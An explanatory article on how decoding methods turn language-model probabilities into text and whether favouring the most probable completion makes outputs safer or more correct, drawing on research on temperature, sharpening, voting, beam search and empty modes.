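# Does the most likely completion tend to be the safer one?

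## How a model's probabilities become a text

A large language model takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and computes how probable each possible continuation is. A second procedure, the decoding method, turns these probabilities into one text. Whoever runs the model chooses the method, which may take the most likely option every time, draw at random, or do something in between. The same model can therefore give a dull, odd or dangerous answer to the same prompt.

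Many decoding methods favor probable text, originally to improve quality. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that searching for the most likely continuation relies on the assumption that the model gives higher probability to better text. The equivalent assumption about safety is that more probable outputs contain fewer security flaws, falsehoods, insults and harmful instructions. Testing it requires first defining "more probable" and "safer", because each has more than one meaning.

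### Tokens and their probabilities

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. At each step the model computes a number z(v), the logit, for every token v, and a function called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

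P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over every token u in the vocabulary.

An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability at every step, even one that would make no sense there. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using whole words. After "I am sleepy. I start a pot of", the word "coffee" has probability 0.661, "water" 0.119, "tea" 0.057, "rice" 0.017 and "chai" 0.012. Even "happy" has a probability of about four in a million.

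Once the decoding method has picked a token, the program appends it to the prompt and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities, until a special end token comes up. The probability of a whole text, its sequence probability, is the product of the steps:

P(text | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The product of several hundred numbers below 1 is tiny, so researchers usually work with its logarithm, the sum of the token log-probabilities. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) observe in *Semantic Uncertainty* that sequence probability tends to shrink exponentially as a text grows. A short answer can therefore outrank a long one just because it is shorter. To compensate, some researchers divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, and this can change which text ranks highest.

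### Picking the tokens

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so in the example it always writes "coffee". Plain sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so "coffee" comes up in about two draws out of three.

Temperature, written T, adjusts the probabilities before the draw:

P_T(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

This amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1 nothing changes, and "coffee" leads "water" by about 5.6 to 1. At T = 0.5 the lead grows to 31 to 1, and at T = 2 it shrinks to 2.4 to 1. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which is why greedy decoding is also called "temperature 0". Theory offers little help in choosing T, and *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the usual practice as ad hoc experimentation for each application.

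Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely but never removes them, whereas truncation does. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps only the k most probable tokens and divides each one's probability by their total probability. With k = 5, the coffee example keeps the five drinks and foods listed above. Their probabilities add up to 0.866, so the probability of "coffee" rises from 0.661 to 0.661/0.866, or 0.76. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) notes that top-k sampling is the same as greedy decoding when k is 1 and plain sampling when k is the size of the vocabulary.

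Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced under the name nucleus sampling, fixes the total probability instead of the number of tokens. It keeps the smallest set V of tokens for which

Σ P(v) ≥ p, with the sum running over v in V,

and rescales as top-k does. With p = 0.8 the set is "coffee", "water" and "tea", which together reach 0.837. Where the model's probabilities are concentrated, the set may hold a single token; where they are spread out, it may hold hundreds.

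Truncation is meant to keep small risks from accumulating. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, plain sampling is then almost certain to draw at least one of them, and everything after it builds on the mistake. But rescaling the remaining probabilities makes any bad token that survives the cut more likely than before, a problem that Holtzman and colleagues raise about large values of k.

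Other methods score more than the next token. Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step to find a highly probable complete text. Reranking orders several finished candidates by a score and returns the top one. Best-of-n draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest score, which may be the sequence's probability or a rating from a separate model.

### Three senses of "most likely"

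The mode is the single text with the highest sequence probability. Greedy decoding may not find it, because the most likely first token can lead to several continuations, none much more likely than the others. Suppose that someone makes a harmful request and the model can give only five answers. The first token is A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). A leads to one of three refusals that differ only in wording, and B leads to either a harmful answer or a harmless one.

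| Text | Calculation | Sequence probability | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wording 1 | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.24 | refusal |
| A, wording 2 | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 | refusal |
| A, wording 3 | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 | refusal |
| B, ending 1 | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 | harmful answer |
| B, ending 2 | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.04 | harmless answer |

Greedy decoding chooses A and then the most likely wording, which produces a refusal whose probability is 0.24. The mode, or most likely whole text, is the harmful answer, at 0.36. But plain sampling gives a refusal 60% of the time, because the probabilities of the three refusal wordings add up to 0.60. "Most likely" can therefore refer to the token chosen at each step, the whole text, or the meaning, and in this example only the most likely whole text is harmful.

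Kuhn and colleagues define the probability of a meaning as the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. In their example, a question about the capital of France, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, so the meaning "Paris" has probability 0.9. In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), Holtzman, West and colleagues use that term for the splitting of one idea among several wordings, such as "computer" and "PC". In the table, a refusal is not the most likely whole text only because its probability is split among three wordings. With a single wording, it would have probability 0.60 and be the most likely completion in every sense.

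The arithmetic doesn't favour refusals either. If the labels were swapped, so that the three wordings after A were harmful and the strong ending after B was a refusal, greedy decoding would be dangerous and the mode would be safe. The example shows only that the senses of "most likely" can give different answers.

The five-sentence example also shows why "lower the temperature" is ambiguous advice. Applying T = 0.5 token by token, as real systems do, lowers the chance of the harmful answer from 36% to about 30%. Applying the same sharpening to whole texts, by squaring the five sequence probabilities and rescaling, raises it from 36% to 51%. The chance of harm also does not simply rise with temperature. Raising T to 2 token by token lowers it slightly, to about 34%, because the harmless ending after B becomes more likely relative to the harmful one.

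A model can also write out a confidence figure, such as "I am 90% sure". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats such a figure separately from the probabilities above, because it is generated text and need not match any of them.

### Common text and preferred text

The probability a model gives to a harmful answer depends on its training. Developers train a base model only to give as much probability as possible to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of human writing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an approximation of the distribution of the training text. High probability in such a model means "typical, not correct", in Aboulalaâ's phrase, because no term in the training objective refers to the world. If most tutorials build a database query in an unsafe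 way, the unsafe way is the probable completion.

A typical completion can also be a good one. Kalai and colleagues observe that models avoid many kinds of error, such as spelling mistakes, where the training text follows a consistent pattern. But a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a wrong date can look just as typical as the right one.

Developers then give most models a second round of training, which produces a post-trained model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early family of post-trained models from OpenAI. The paper's reason for the second round is that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following instructions "helpfully and safely". The procedure has three steps. First, contractors write examples of good answers, and the model trains on them. Next,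 contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn a higher predicted reward.

In that last step developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. For a prompt x and an answer y, they maximise the average reward r(x, y) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have drifted from those of the starting, or reference, model. The ideal solution has a simple form:

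P_new(y | x) ∝ P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results so that they total 1. If the refusals and the harmless answer in the example above have a reward of 1, the harmful answer has a reward of 0, and β = 0.5, the rewarded answers' probabilities are multiplied by about 7.4. After rescaling, the harmful answer drops from 0.36 to 0.07, and the most common refusal becomes the mode, at 0.35. The most probable text has changed from dangerous to safe under the same decoding method. An experiment on a base model may therefore be of little use in predicting how a post-trained one behaves.

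The factor is never zero, so the harmful answer stays possible. The reward also reflects what particular people liked. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. A labeller who misses a security flaw or a confident falsehood will reward it.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe post-training as redistributing probability within the model's existing distribution. They add that sufficiently detailed rewards, with credit for partial progress, can teach behaviour that had almost no probability in the base model. Post-training also tends to narrow the spread of answers, so changing the temperature has less effect. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) attributes much of the narrowing to stock opening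 words such as "Sure", which steer what follows.

### What "safer" means

Safer code has fewer vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Security researchers usually classify them by their numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. A program can pass every functional test and still be open to attack.

For factual questions, safer means fewer false statements. Plausible falsehoods matter most. Kalai and colleagues call them hallucinations and divide plausible texts into valid texts and errors, where "I don't know" can count as valid. The term "fabrication" is narrower and means an invented answer to a question about something that is not in the source material.

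*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measures toxicity with Perspective API, an automated tool for detecting comments that are "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. The tool gives each text a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the usual threshold for toxicity. It is known to overestimate toxicity in texts that merely mention a minority identity and in texts written in African American English.

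When a request is harmful, such as one for help with fraud, the unsafe outcome is an answer that actually helps. Researchers generally use another model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer is harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), the judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counts as harmful. A refusal counts as safe, and so would a refusal of an innocent question, so an assistant with a low rate of harm may still be useless.

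### Average harm and the worst of many samples

Each of these measures can describe a typical output or the worst of many, and a decoding method may improve one without improving the other. Let p be the probability that a single sample for a given prompt is harmful, which Angell and colleagues call the query-risk. The mean of p over a set of prompts is the average rate of harm. The chance that at least one of n independent samples is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the five-answer example after post-training, p is 0.07, but ten samples have a 52% chance of including a harmful answer.

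*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the aggregate risk of n different prompts, with risks p₁ to pₙ, in the same way, as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If a public service receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, it will produce one harmful output a day on average and at least one on about 63% of days. A small probability like this, which a single test sample will usually miss, is called a tail risk.

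Toxicity researchers make the same distinction. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) reports both average toxicity, the mean score over all completions, and expected maximum toxicity, the mean of each prompt's highest score. Gehman and colleagues use the expected maximum over 25 completions and the chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic.

Greedy decoding returns the same text every time, apart from small technical variations, so the probability p of a harmful answer is either 0 or 1 for each prompt. Suppose that each of 100 prompts has a 1% risk of a harmful answer under sampling, while under greedy decoding one prompt always gives a harmful answer and the other 99 never do. The average rate of harm is 1% in both cases, but a user who tries every prompt 100 times can expect at least one harmful answer from about 63 of the prompts under sampling, and from one under greedy decoding.

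## Whether more probable answers are more often correct

Favouring probable text makes outputs safer only if the safe texts are the more probable ones for the prompt in question. A short formula makes this exact. Suppose that a decoding method draws whole texts in proportion to p^α, where p is a text's sequence probability. An exponent α above 1 sharpens the distribution, moving probability from unlikely texts to likely ones, and an α below 1 flattens it. Let f be any property of a text, such as 1 for secure code and 0 for insecure code. According to Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, the average of f then changes with α at the rate

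d/dα E[f] = Cov(f, log p)

The covariance, computed over texts drawn at the current α, is positive when texts with the property tend to be more probable than texts without it. A small increase in α multiplies each text's weight by a factor that grows with log p, so any property that goes with a high log p, good or bad, becomes more common.

Suppose a prompt has only two completions, a secure one with probability 0.3 and an insecure one with probability 0.7. Sharpening to α = 2 gives them weights of 0.09 and 0.49, which lowers the secure completion's share from 30% to 15.5%. Flattening to α = 0.5 gives them weights of 0.548 and 0.837, which raises its share to 39.6%. If the probabilities are swapped, sharpening to α = 2 raises the secure share from 70% to 84.5%, and flattening to α = 0.5 lowers it to 60.4%.

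With more than two completions, the covariance can change sign as α increases. Suppose two texts with the right answer have probability 0.25 each, one text with a wrong answer has 0.30, and twenty texts with other wrong answers have 0.01 each. At α = 1, half the draws are correct. The share rises to 58% at α = 2 because the twenty unlikely texts are rarely drawn, then falls to 49% at α = 4 and 32% at α = 8 as the most likely text, which is wrong, makes up more of the draws.

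### Sharpening tokens is a different operation

Ordinary temperature does not draw texts in proportion to p^α. Because temperature rescales at every step, setting T = 1/α gives a whole text the probability

p^α / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where Zₜ is the sum, over all the tokens that could have come at step t, of their probabilities raised to the power α. If the product of the Zs were the same for every text, the two operations would agree. But each Z depends on the tokens before it. It is close to 1 where the model is nearly certain and much smaller where many tokens are plausible, so temperature is kinder than whole-text sharpening to texts that pass through uncertain steps.

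In the five-answer example from the previous section, temperature at T = 0.5 squares the total probability of each first token, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and A's share grows to 69%. Whole-text sharpening squares the probability of each of the five texts and then adds up the results for each first token. The three refusals after A now total 0.122 and the two answers after B total 0.131, so B moves slightly ahead. This is why temperature cut the harmful answer to 30% and whole-text sharpening raised it to 51%.

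*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compares a token that leads to a single possible continuation with a more probable token whose probability is spread evenly over N continuations. Lowering the temperature always favors the more probable token. Whole-text sharpening favors the token with one continuation unless it is less probable by a factor of more than N^(1−1/α), which is 8 when N = 16 and α = 4. Karan and Du consider this an advantage in reasoning problems, where a token can look good on average and still lead only to weak continuations. The same effect would put a refusal at a disadvantage if the model could word it in sixteen ways.

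The covariance rule therefore needs a change before it applies to temperature. For temperature, the relevant covariance is between f and a sum over all steps of the chosen token's log-probability minus the average log-probability at that step. A text can have a high sum without having an especially high sequence probability.

### Comparing different questions

The sign of the covariance has to be measured. Zenn and Geiping measured correctness in seven open models, each in a base and a post-trained version: Qwen3 in four sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Olmo3. They took up to 500 questions from each of six benchmarks: MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MedQA (medical exam questions), HumanEval (short programming tasks), IFEval (instructions about the form of an answer) and the abstract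 algebra, anatomy and astronomy parts of MMLU (a general knowledge test).

Zenn and Geiping ran eight decoding methods. Four work token by token: low temperature, top-k, top-p and ε-sampling, which drops every token below a fixed probability. The other four are meant to produce whole texts with high probability. They are beam search, best-of-n scored by sequence probability, and two versions of power sampling, which attempts to draw texts in proportion to p^α. The results let Zenn and Geiping test whether probability goes with correctness at four levels: among answers to different questions in a benchmark, among answers to one question, among settings of one method, and among methods.

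When answers to different questions are compared, the more probable ones are usually more often correct. Zenn and Geiping sorted each benchmark's answers by log-probability into ten equal groups and correlated the groups' average log-probability with their share of correct answers. On MATH500 the correlation was nearly perfect. It was weaker on the other benchmarks but mostly positive for post-trained models, and the decoding method made little difference. Averaging within groups hides a lot of scatter, so these coefficients overstate how well log-probability predicts whether any one answer is correct. A rank correlation showed the same pattern with less extreme values.

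Base models on IFEval were the clear exception. Their correlations were often strongly negative, meaning that more probable answers followed the instructions less often. Zenn and Geiping suggest that these models may have seen little instruction-following text, or that they can't distinguish likely answers that follow the formatting rules from likely answers that ignore them. IFEval is arguably the closest of the six benchmarks to safety, because following a rule against harmful help, like following a rule about format, can mean departing from the typical continuation. After post-training, the IFEval correlations were positive but small.

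The link between probability and correctness was also stronger where models were more accurate. Across combinations of dataset, model and method, accuracy correlated with the strength of the link at r = 0.66 for base models and r = 0.59 for post-trained ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, had found a similar pattern in 14 chat models answering multiple-choice questions. The probability of the chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones better in the more accurate models, but those models were no better calibrated. A developer can therefore use probabilities to rank answers by reliability without treating them as the actual chances of being correct.

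### Comparing answers to the same question

Choosing among several answers to one question requires comparing those answers with each other, and Zenn and Geiping found almost no relationship between their probability and correctness. They drew 32 answers to each question at T = 0.25 and computed a rank correlation between log-probability and correctness for each question separately. The correlations spread symmetrically around zero, with likelier answers better on some questions and worse on others, and only MATH500 had a positive average. Questions that a model usually got right tended to have more positive correlations, but the correlations varied so much that the ranges overlapped.

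*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) uses a made-up case to show how both findings can hold at once. In it, a model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Every answer to an easy question gets a score of 0.95, and every answer to a hard one gets 0.05. The score is perfectly calibrated, and someone who keeps only the high-scoring answers will be right 95% of the time. But it can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question, because both get the same score.

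Statisticians express the point as a decomposition. Over a whole benchmark,

total covariance = average covariance within questions + covariance between the questions' averages

Sharpening can make the likelier answers to each prompt more common, but it doesn't change the mix of hard and easy prompts, so only the first term on the right affects how accuracy changes with α. The strong correlations on most benchmarks may come largely from the second term. Zenn and Geiping's near-zero average is a rank correlation at a single temperature, so it doesn't prove that the first term is exactly zero. A low sequence probability can be a good reason to send an answer to a human reviewer or have the system decline to answer, but it is a much weaker reason to prefer one draft over another for the same prompt.

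The same weakness shows up in voting, where a program draws several answers and returns the most common one. Zenn and Geiping found that giving likelier answers more weight often hurt, though it should help if likelier answers are usually better. With answers drawn at low temperature, a plain majority vote generally beat a vote weighted by probability. Voting over power samples instead of ordinary ones mostly helped on MATH500 and mostly hurt on GPQA and MMLU.

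Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found larger losses with stronger weights. They drew eight answers per problem from three newer models and weighted each one by p³, which mimics sharpening to α = 4. Weighting lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was on olympiad-level mathematics problems, where one model scored 34.1% with plain voting but 15.7% with weighting, less than the 21.5% it got from a single answer.

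In a representative case, Yang and colleagues found that sharpening raised the total probability of correct texts from 0.433 to 0.464 on average but made the vote less accurate, because the probability of the strongest wrong answer rose even more. The earlier example with 23 texts is similar. At α = 1, the right answer has a probability of 0.50 and the next most likely answer has 0.30, so a large enough vote picks the right one. At α = 4, the wrong answer leads by 0.51 to 0.49, although the share of correct texts has hardly changed.

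Taubenfeld and colleagues did get a small benefit from weighted voting, improving on plain voting by about 1% in relative terms. They weighted answers by average probability per token, and tuned the strength of the weighting for each model on a tenth of the data. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, this score was higher for the right one 59.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and using the probability of "yes" as the score, raised the figure to 62.3%. So, at least on the mathematics and reasoning tests they used, these scores give some help in telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question, and mild weighting can exploit this. Weights of p³ are much stronger. If two long answers differ by 10 in log-probability, the more probable one gets about ten trillion times the vote of the other.

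### Changing the settings or the method

Most people who adjust a model's decoding change a setting rather than choose among finished answers. Zenn and Geiping checked whether settings that produce more probable texts also produce more correct ones. They varied temperature between 0.25 and 0.7, and both the k of top-k and the n of best-of-n between 8 and 32, among other settings. Moving a setting in the direction meant to raise probability almost always did so, but accuracy rose about as often as it fell, with no pattern that held across models and benchmarks.

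The comparison used a temperature of 0.25 as the baseline and gave every other method its best setting, chosen with knowledge of the results. Even with that advantage, no method reliably beat the baseline on all the benchmarks. Power sampling consistently found more probable texts, but they were sometimes more accurate and sometimes less. Token-by-token methods often produced less probable texts that were more often correct.

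Beam search did badly, but this is weak evidence about whether very probable text is dangerous. Zenn and Geiping used a standard implementation that divides each text's log-probability by its length, so it searched for texts with a high average log-probability per token rather than for the mode, the single most probable text. With two or three beams, it returned unusually long texts that were often less probable in total than the baseline's, and often less accurate too. When they measured log-probability per token instead, many of the beam-search results changed sign.

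### The case for sharpening

Karan and Du reached a far more favourable conclusion. They started from work on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that here rewards answers a program has verified as correct. Models trained this way mostly produce texts that were already probable under the base model. Karan and Du reasoned that if the training only sharpens the base model, making its probable texts even more probable, then sharpening it directly should work nearly as well.

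Sampling exactly from p^α would require adding up p^α over every possible text, so they approximated it. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then compares the weights of the old and new versions under p^α, corrected for how likely the rewriting step is to produce each one. The program always keeps the new version if its corrected weight is higher, and sometimes keeps it if the weight is lower. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. At α = 4, it generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

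On MATH500, the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with plain sampling, 69.0% at T = 0.25 and 74.8% with power sampling, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning on similar problems. On HumanEval, the scores in the same order were 32.9%, 51.2%, 57.3% and 53.7%, so power sampling beat the reinforcement-trained model on a task outside that model's training. Results were less consistent on AlpacaEval, where another model judges answers for general helpfulness. T = 0.25 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.05 to 5.29, while power sampling raised it to 8.59. With Phi-3.5-mini, low temperature did slightly better than power sampling.

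Much of the apparent conflict with Zenn and Geiping comes from a difference in baselines. In the MATH500 example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained. Zenn and Geiping used a temperature of 0.25 as their baseline, so they measured only what further sharpening adds.

Post-training also matters. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) compared several methods on base and post-trained models. Its best-of-n method picks the sample with the highest average log-probability per token. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

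| Model | Benchmark | Baseline decoding | T = 0.25 | Power sampling | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | MATH500 | 39.0 | 63.1 | 70.6 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | GPQA | 28.6 | 31.4 | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | MATH500 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | GPQA | 35.9 | 35.1 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, post-trained | MATH500 | 38.9 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 43.8 |
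| Phi-3.5-mini, post-trained | GPQA | 29.1 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 28.7 |

Sampling at low temperature raised the MATH500 score of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by 24 points and that of the post-trained version by about two. On GPQA, sharpening barely changed the scores of either post-trained model. Developers almost always deploy post-trained models, so the large gains occurred in a kind of model that few users encounter.

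Talwar and colleagues also doubt that the power samplers really sample from p^α. The version in the table keeps a pool of partial texts and regularly copies those with the most weight. In one run, a pool of 64 shrank to the equivalent of about eight within 64 tokens, and by the end every text in it had grown from one of six beginnings. Such a program behaves like a search for probable text, and α has little effect on it. Zenn and Geiping used the same sampler, so their power-sampling results are also evidence about searching for probable text more than about sampling from p^α.

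Another limit appears on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Karan and Du's sampler on three base models. It beat ordinary sampling by 2.35 to 3.50 points on MATH500, but on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, it did no better than greedy decoding overall. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 16.7% on the 2024 problems and 20.4% on the 2025 ones, while greedy decoding scored 20.0% and 23.3%. The share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition nearly doubled to 13.1%. These results fit the pattern that probability is a better guide where the model is already accurate.

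Karan and Du don't recommend taking the most probable text, and they note that maximising likelihood is not necessarily the best way to reason. On MATH500, they found that accuracy was highest at α = 4 but changed little above α = 2.

### Text length

Sequence probability favours short texts, so length alone could produce some of these correlations. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several answers to the same question and finds the shortest chain of reasoning more accurate than the longest, by up to 34.5 percentage points. A method that picks probable texts could therefore gain accuracy by picking short ones. If hard questions lead to longer answers that are more often wrong, that would also create a correlation between probability and correctness across a benchmark.

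*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) points out that some automatic measures of correctness favour short answers, as sequence probability does. Sequence probability then looks like a better predictor of correctness than it is, because both scores partly depend on length.

The usual remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, but this average favours long answers. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) finds that tokens late in a text tend to be more probable, with the average log-probability rising by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) also warns that averaging can over-correct.

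Zenn and Geiping repeated their analysis with log-probability per token. The rank correlations across questions barely changed. Many individual comparisons between methods changed sign, but they still showed no consistent direction. Apart from beam search, the methods produced texts of similar length. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the main results, but it could be a partial cause, because dividing by length is not the same as comparing answers of equal length.

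Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the sharpened distribution p^α directly, without a sampler. The post-trained Qwen2.5-7B improved to 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best scores in their experiment, but the base version collapsed into answers too short to be useful. Karan and Du's sampler did not have this problem, and its MATH500 answers were slightly longer than the base model's, at 679 tokens against 600. Talwar and colleagues argue that samplers avoid the collapse because they never get close to p^α.

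A preference for short texts would have mixed effects on safety. It would favor a one-line refusal over a page of harmful instructions, but it would also favor a program that uses its input unchecked over a longer one that checks it first.

### From correct answers to harmless ones

Zenn and Geiping tested models with up to about 8 billion parameters, capped answers at 3,072 tokens, and switched off the models' long reasoning mode. When they switched it on in Qwen3, accuracy fell on three of the six benchmarks, mainly because many answers reached the cap before finishing. Yang and colleagues allowed longer answers, up to 16,384 tokens, in their voting tests, and Taubenfeld and colleagues included a larger model, with 123 billion parameters. If the link between probability and correctness keeps strengthening as accuracy rises, it should be stronger in today's best systems, but this is an extrapolation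 from small models.

The covariance rule applies to harm as well as correctness, but the sign of the covariance for correctness doesn't determine its sign for harm. A correct answer to a request for help with fraud is harmful, and working code can still be insecure.

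## Searching for the single most probable text

Taking "the most likely completion is the safest" literally means looking for the mode, the most probable whole text, rather than favouring probable tokens one step at a time. Machine translation researchers developed better ways to search for the mode and found that, past a certain point, better searches gave worse translations, many of them empty.

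### Beam search on a small tree

There are too many possible texts to score them all. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the possible translations of up to 20 words outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Beam search therefore keeps only a fixed number of partial texts, called the beam width. At each step, it extends each partial text by every token in the vocabulary and keeps the most probable results. A text that has reached the end token remains a candidate but is not extended. The search stops when the most probable text in the beam is complete.

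Suppose a model is translating a short sentence about a cat. The first token could be "The" (probability 0.5), "A" (0.3) or the end token (0.2), which would make the translation empty. With a beam width of two, the search runs as follows.

| Step | Candidates and their probabilities | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The" 0.50, "A" 0.30, empty text 0.20 | "The", "A" |
| 2 | "A cat" 0.27, "The cat" 0.25, "The kitten" 0.15, "The pet" 0.10, "A kitten" 0.03 | "A cat", "The cat" |
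| 3 | "A cat sleeps" 0.162, "A cat is" 0.108, "The cat sleeps" 0.100, "The cat is" 0.075, "The cat naps" 0.075 | "A cat sleeps", "A cat is" |
| 4 | "A cat sleeps" (complete) 0.162, "A cat is sleeping" 0.108 | the search stops |

For simplicity, each of the two texts left after step 3 has only one possible ending. Greedy decoding would have chosen "The" first and produced "The cat sleeps", which has probability 0.10, so beam search has found a more probable sentence. But it has missed the mode, which is the empty text at 0.20. With a beam width of three, the search keeps the empty text at the first step, ranks it best at the third, and returns it.

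Length normalisation divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, here including the end token. "A cat sleeps" scores −1.82/4, or −0.455, and "A cat is sleeping" scores −2.23/5, or −0.445, so the longer sentence now ranks first. The empty text comes last, at −1.61. Aboulalaâ generalises this by dividing by the length raised to a power α, which lets a developer choose how strongly to correct. The correction can overshoot, as it did in Zenn and Geiping's beam search.

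### What better searches found

In the statistical translation systems that preceded neural networks, a wider beam usually found translations that were both more probable and better. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether this held for neural systems in eight language pairs. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's words and phrases match a human one. Quality peaked at beam widths between 4 (Czech to English) and about 30 (English to Romanian), then fell in almost every case, mainly because wider beams found shorter translations. Length normalisation raised the best score in five of the eight pairs, but quality still dropped once the beam was wide enough.

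In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) found that widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 for Russian-to-English translation lowered BLEU by more than 20 points. At a width of 1,000, 37.3% of the translations were empty. Adding a tuned bonus for each word recovered 22 points.

Stahlberg and Byrne then searched for the most probable translation of each of 2,169 English news sentences into German. Their program starts with one complete translation from beam search. Adding a token can only lower a text's log-probability, so the program can discard every partial text that already scores lower than the complete translation. It continues until there are no partial texts left to check.

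| Method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Even with a larger, highly tuned system, it was empty for 25.8% of sentences. Beam search worked well because it usually failed to find the most probable translation.

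Stahlberg and Byrne also tried ruling out very short translations, but the most probable remaining translation was still often less than half as long as the source. When they fixed the length to that of the beam-search translation, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0 on the sentences they could process in time. Finding a more probable text of the same length therefore neither helped nor hurt, so the damage came from comparing texts of different lengths.

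General-purpose language models have the same problem. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) found the exact modes of three models with 7 billion parameters for 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA, a base model, and for 16% and 7.7% with Alpaca and Guanaco, two post-trained versions of it. Guanaco's mode was often just a fragment of the prompt. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with a single answer. The mode did worst on open-ended requests, which have many good answers.

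### Why the mode can be so untypical

If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the whole text has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. An empty answer consists of only the end token. If the model gives that token a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the first step, the empty answer is more probable than the 100-token text, although a user drawing samples would almost never see an empty answer.

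Better training may not solve this problem. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and training data in which a small share ε of the examples are bad, split evenly among ten texts. A perfectly trained model gives each good abstract a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad text a probability of ε/10. The most probable text is a good abstract only if ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. With only 20 good texts, as for translations of a simple sentence, the limit is one third.

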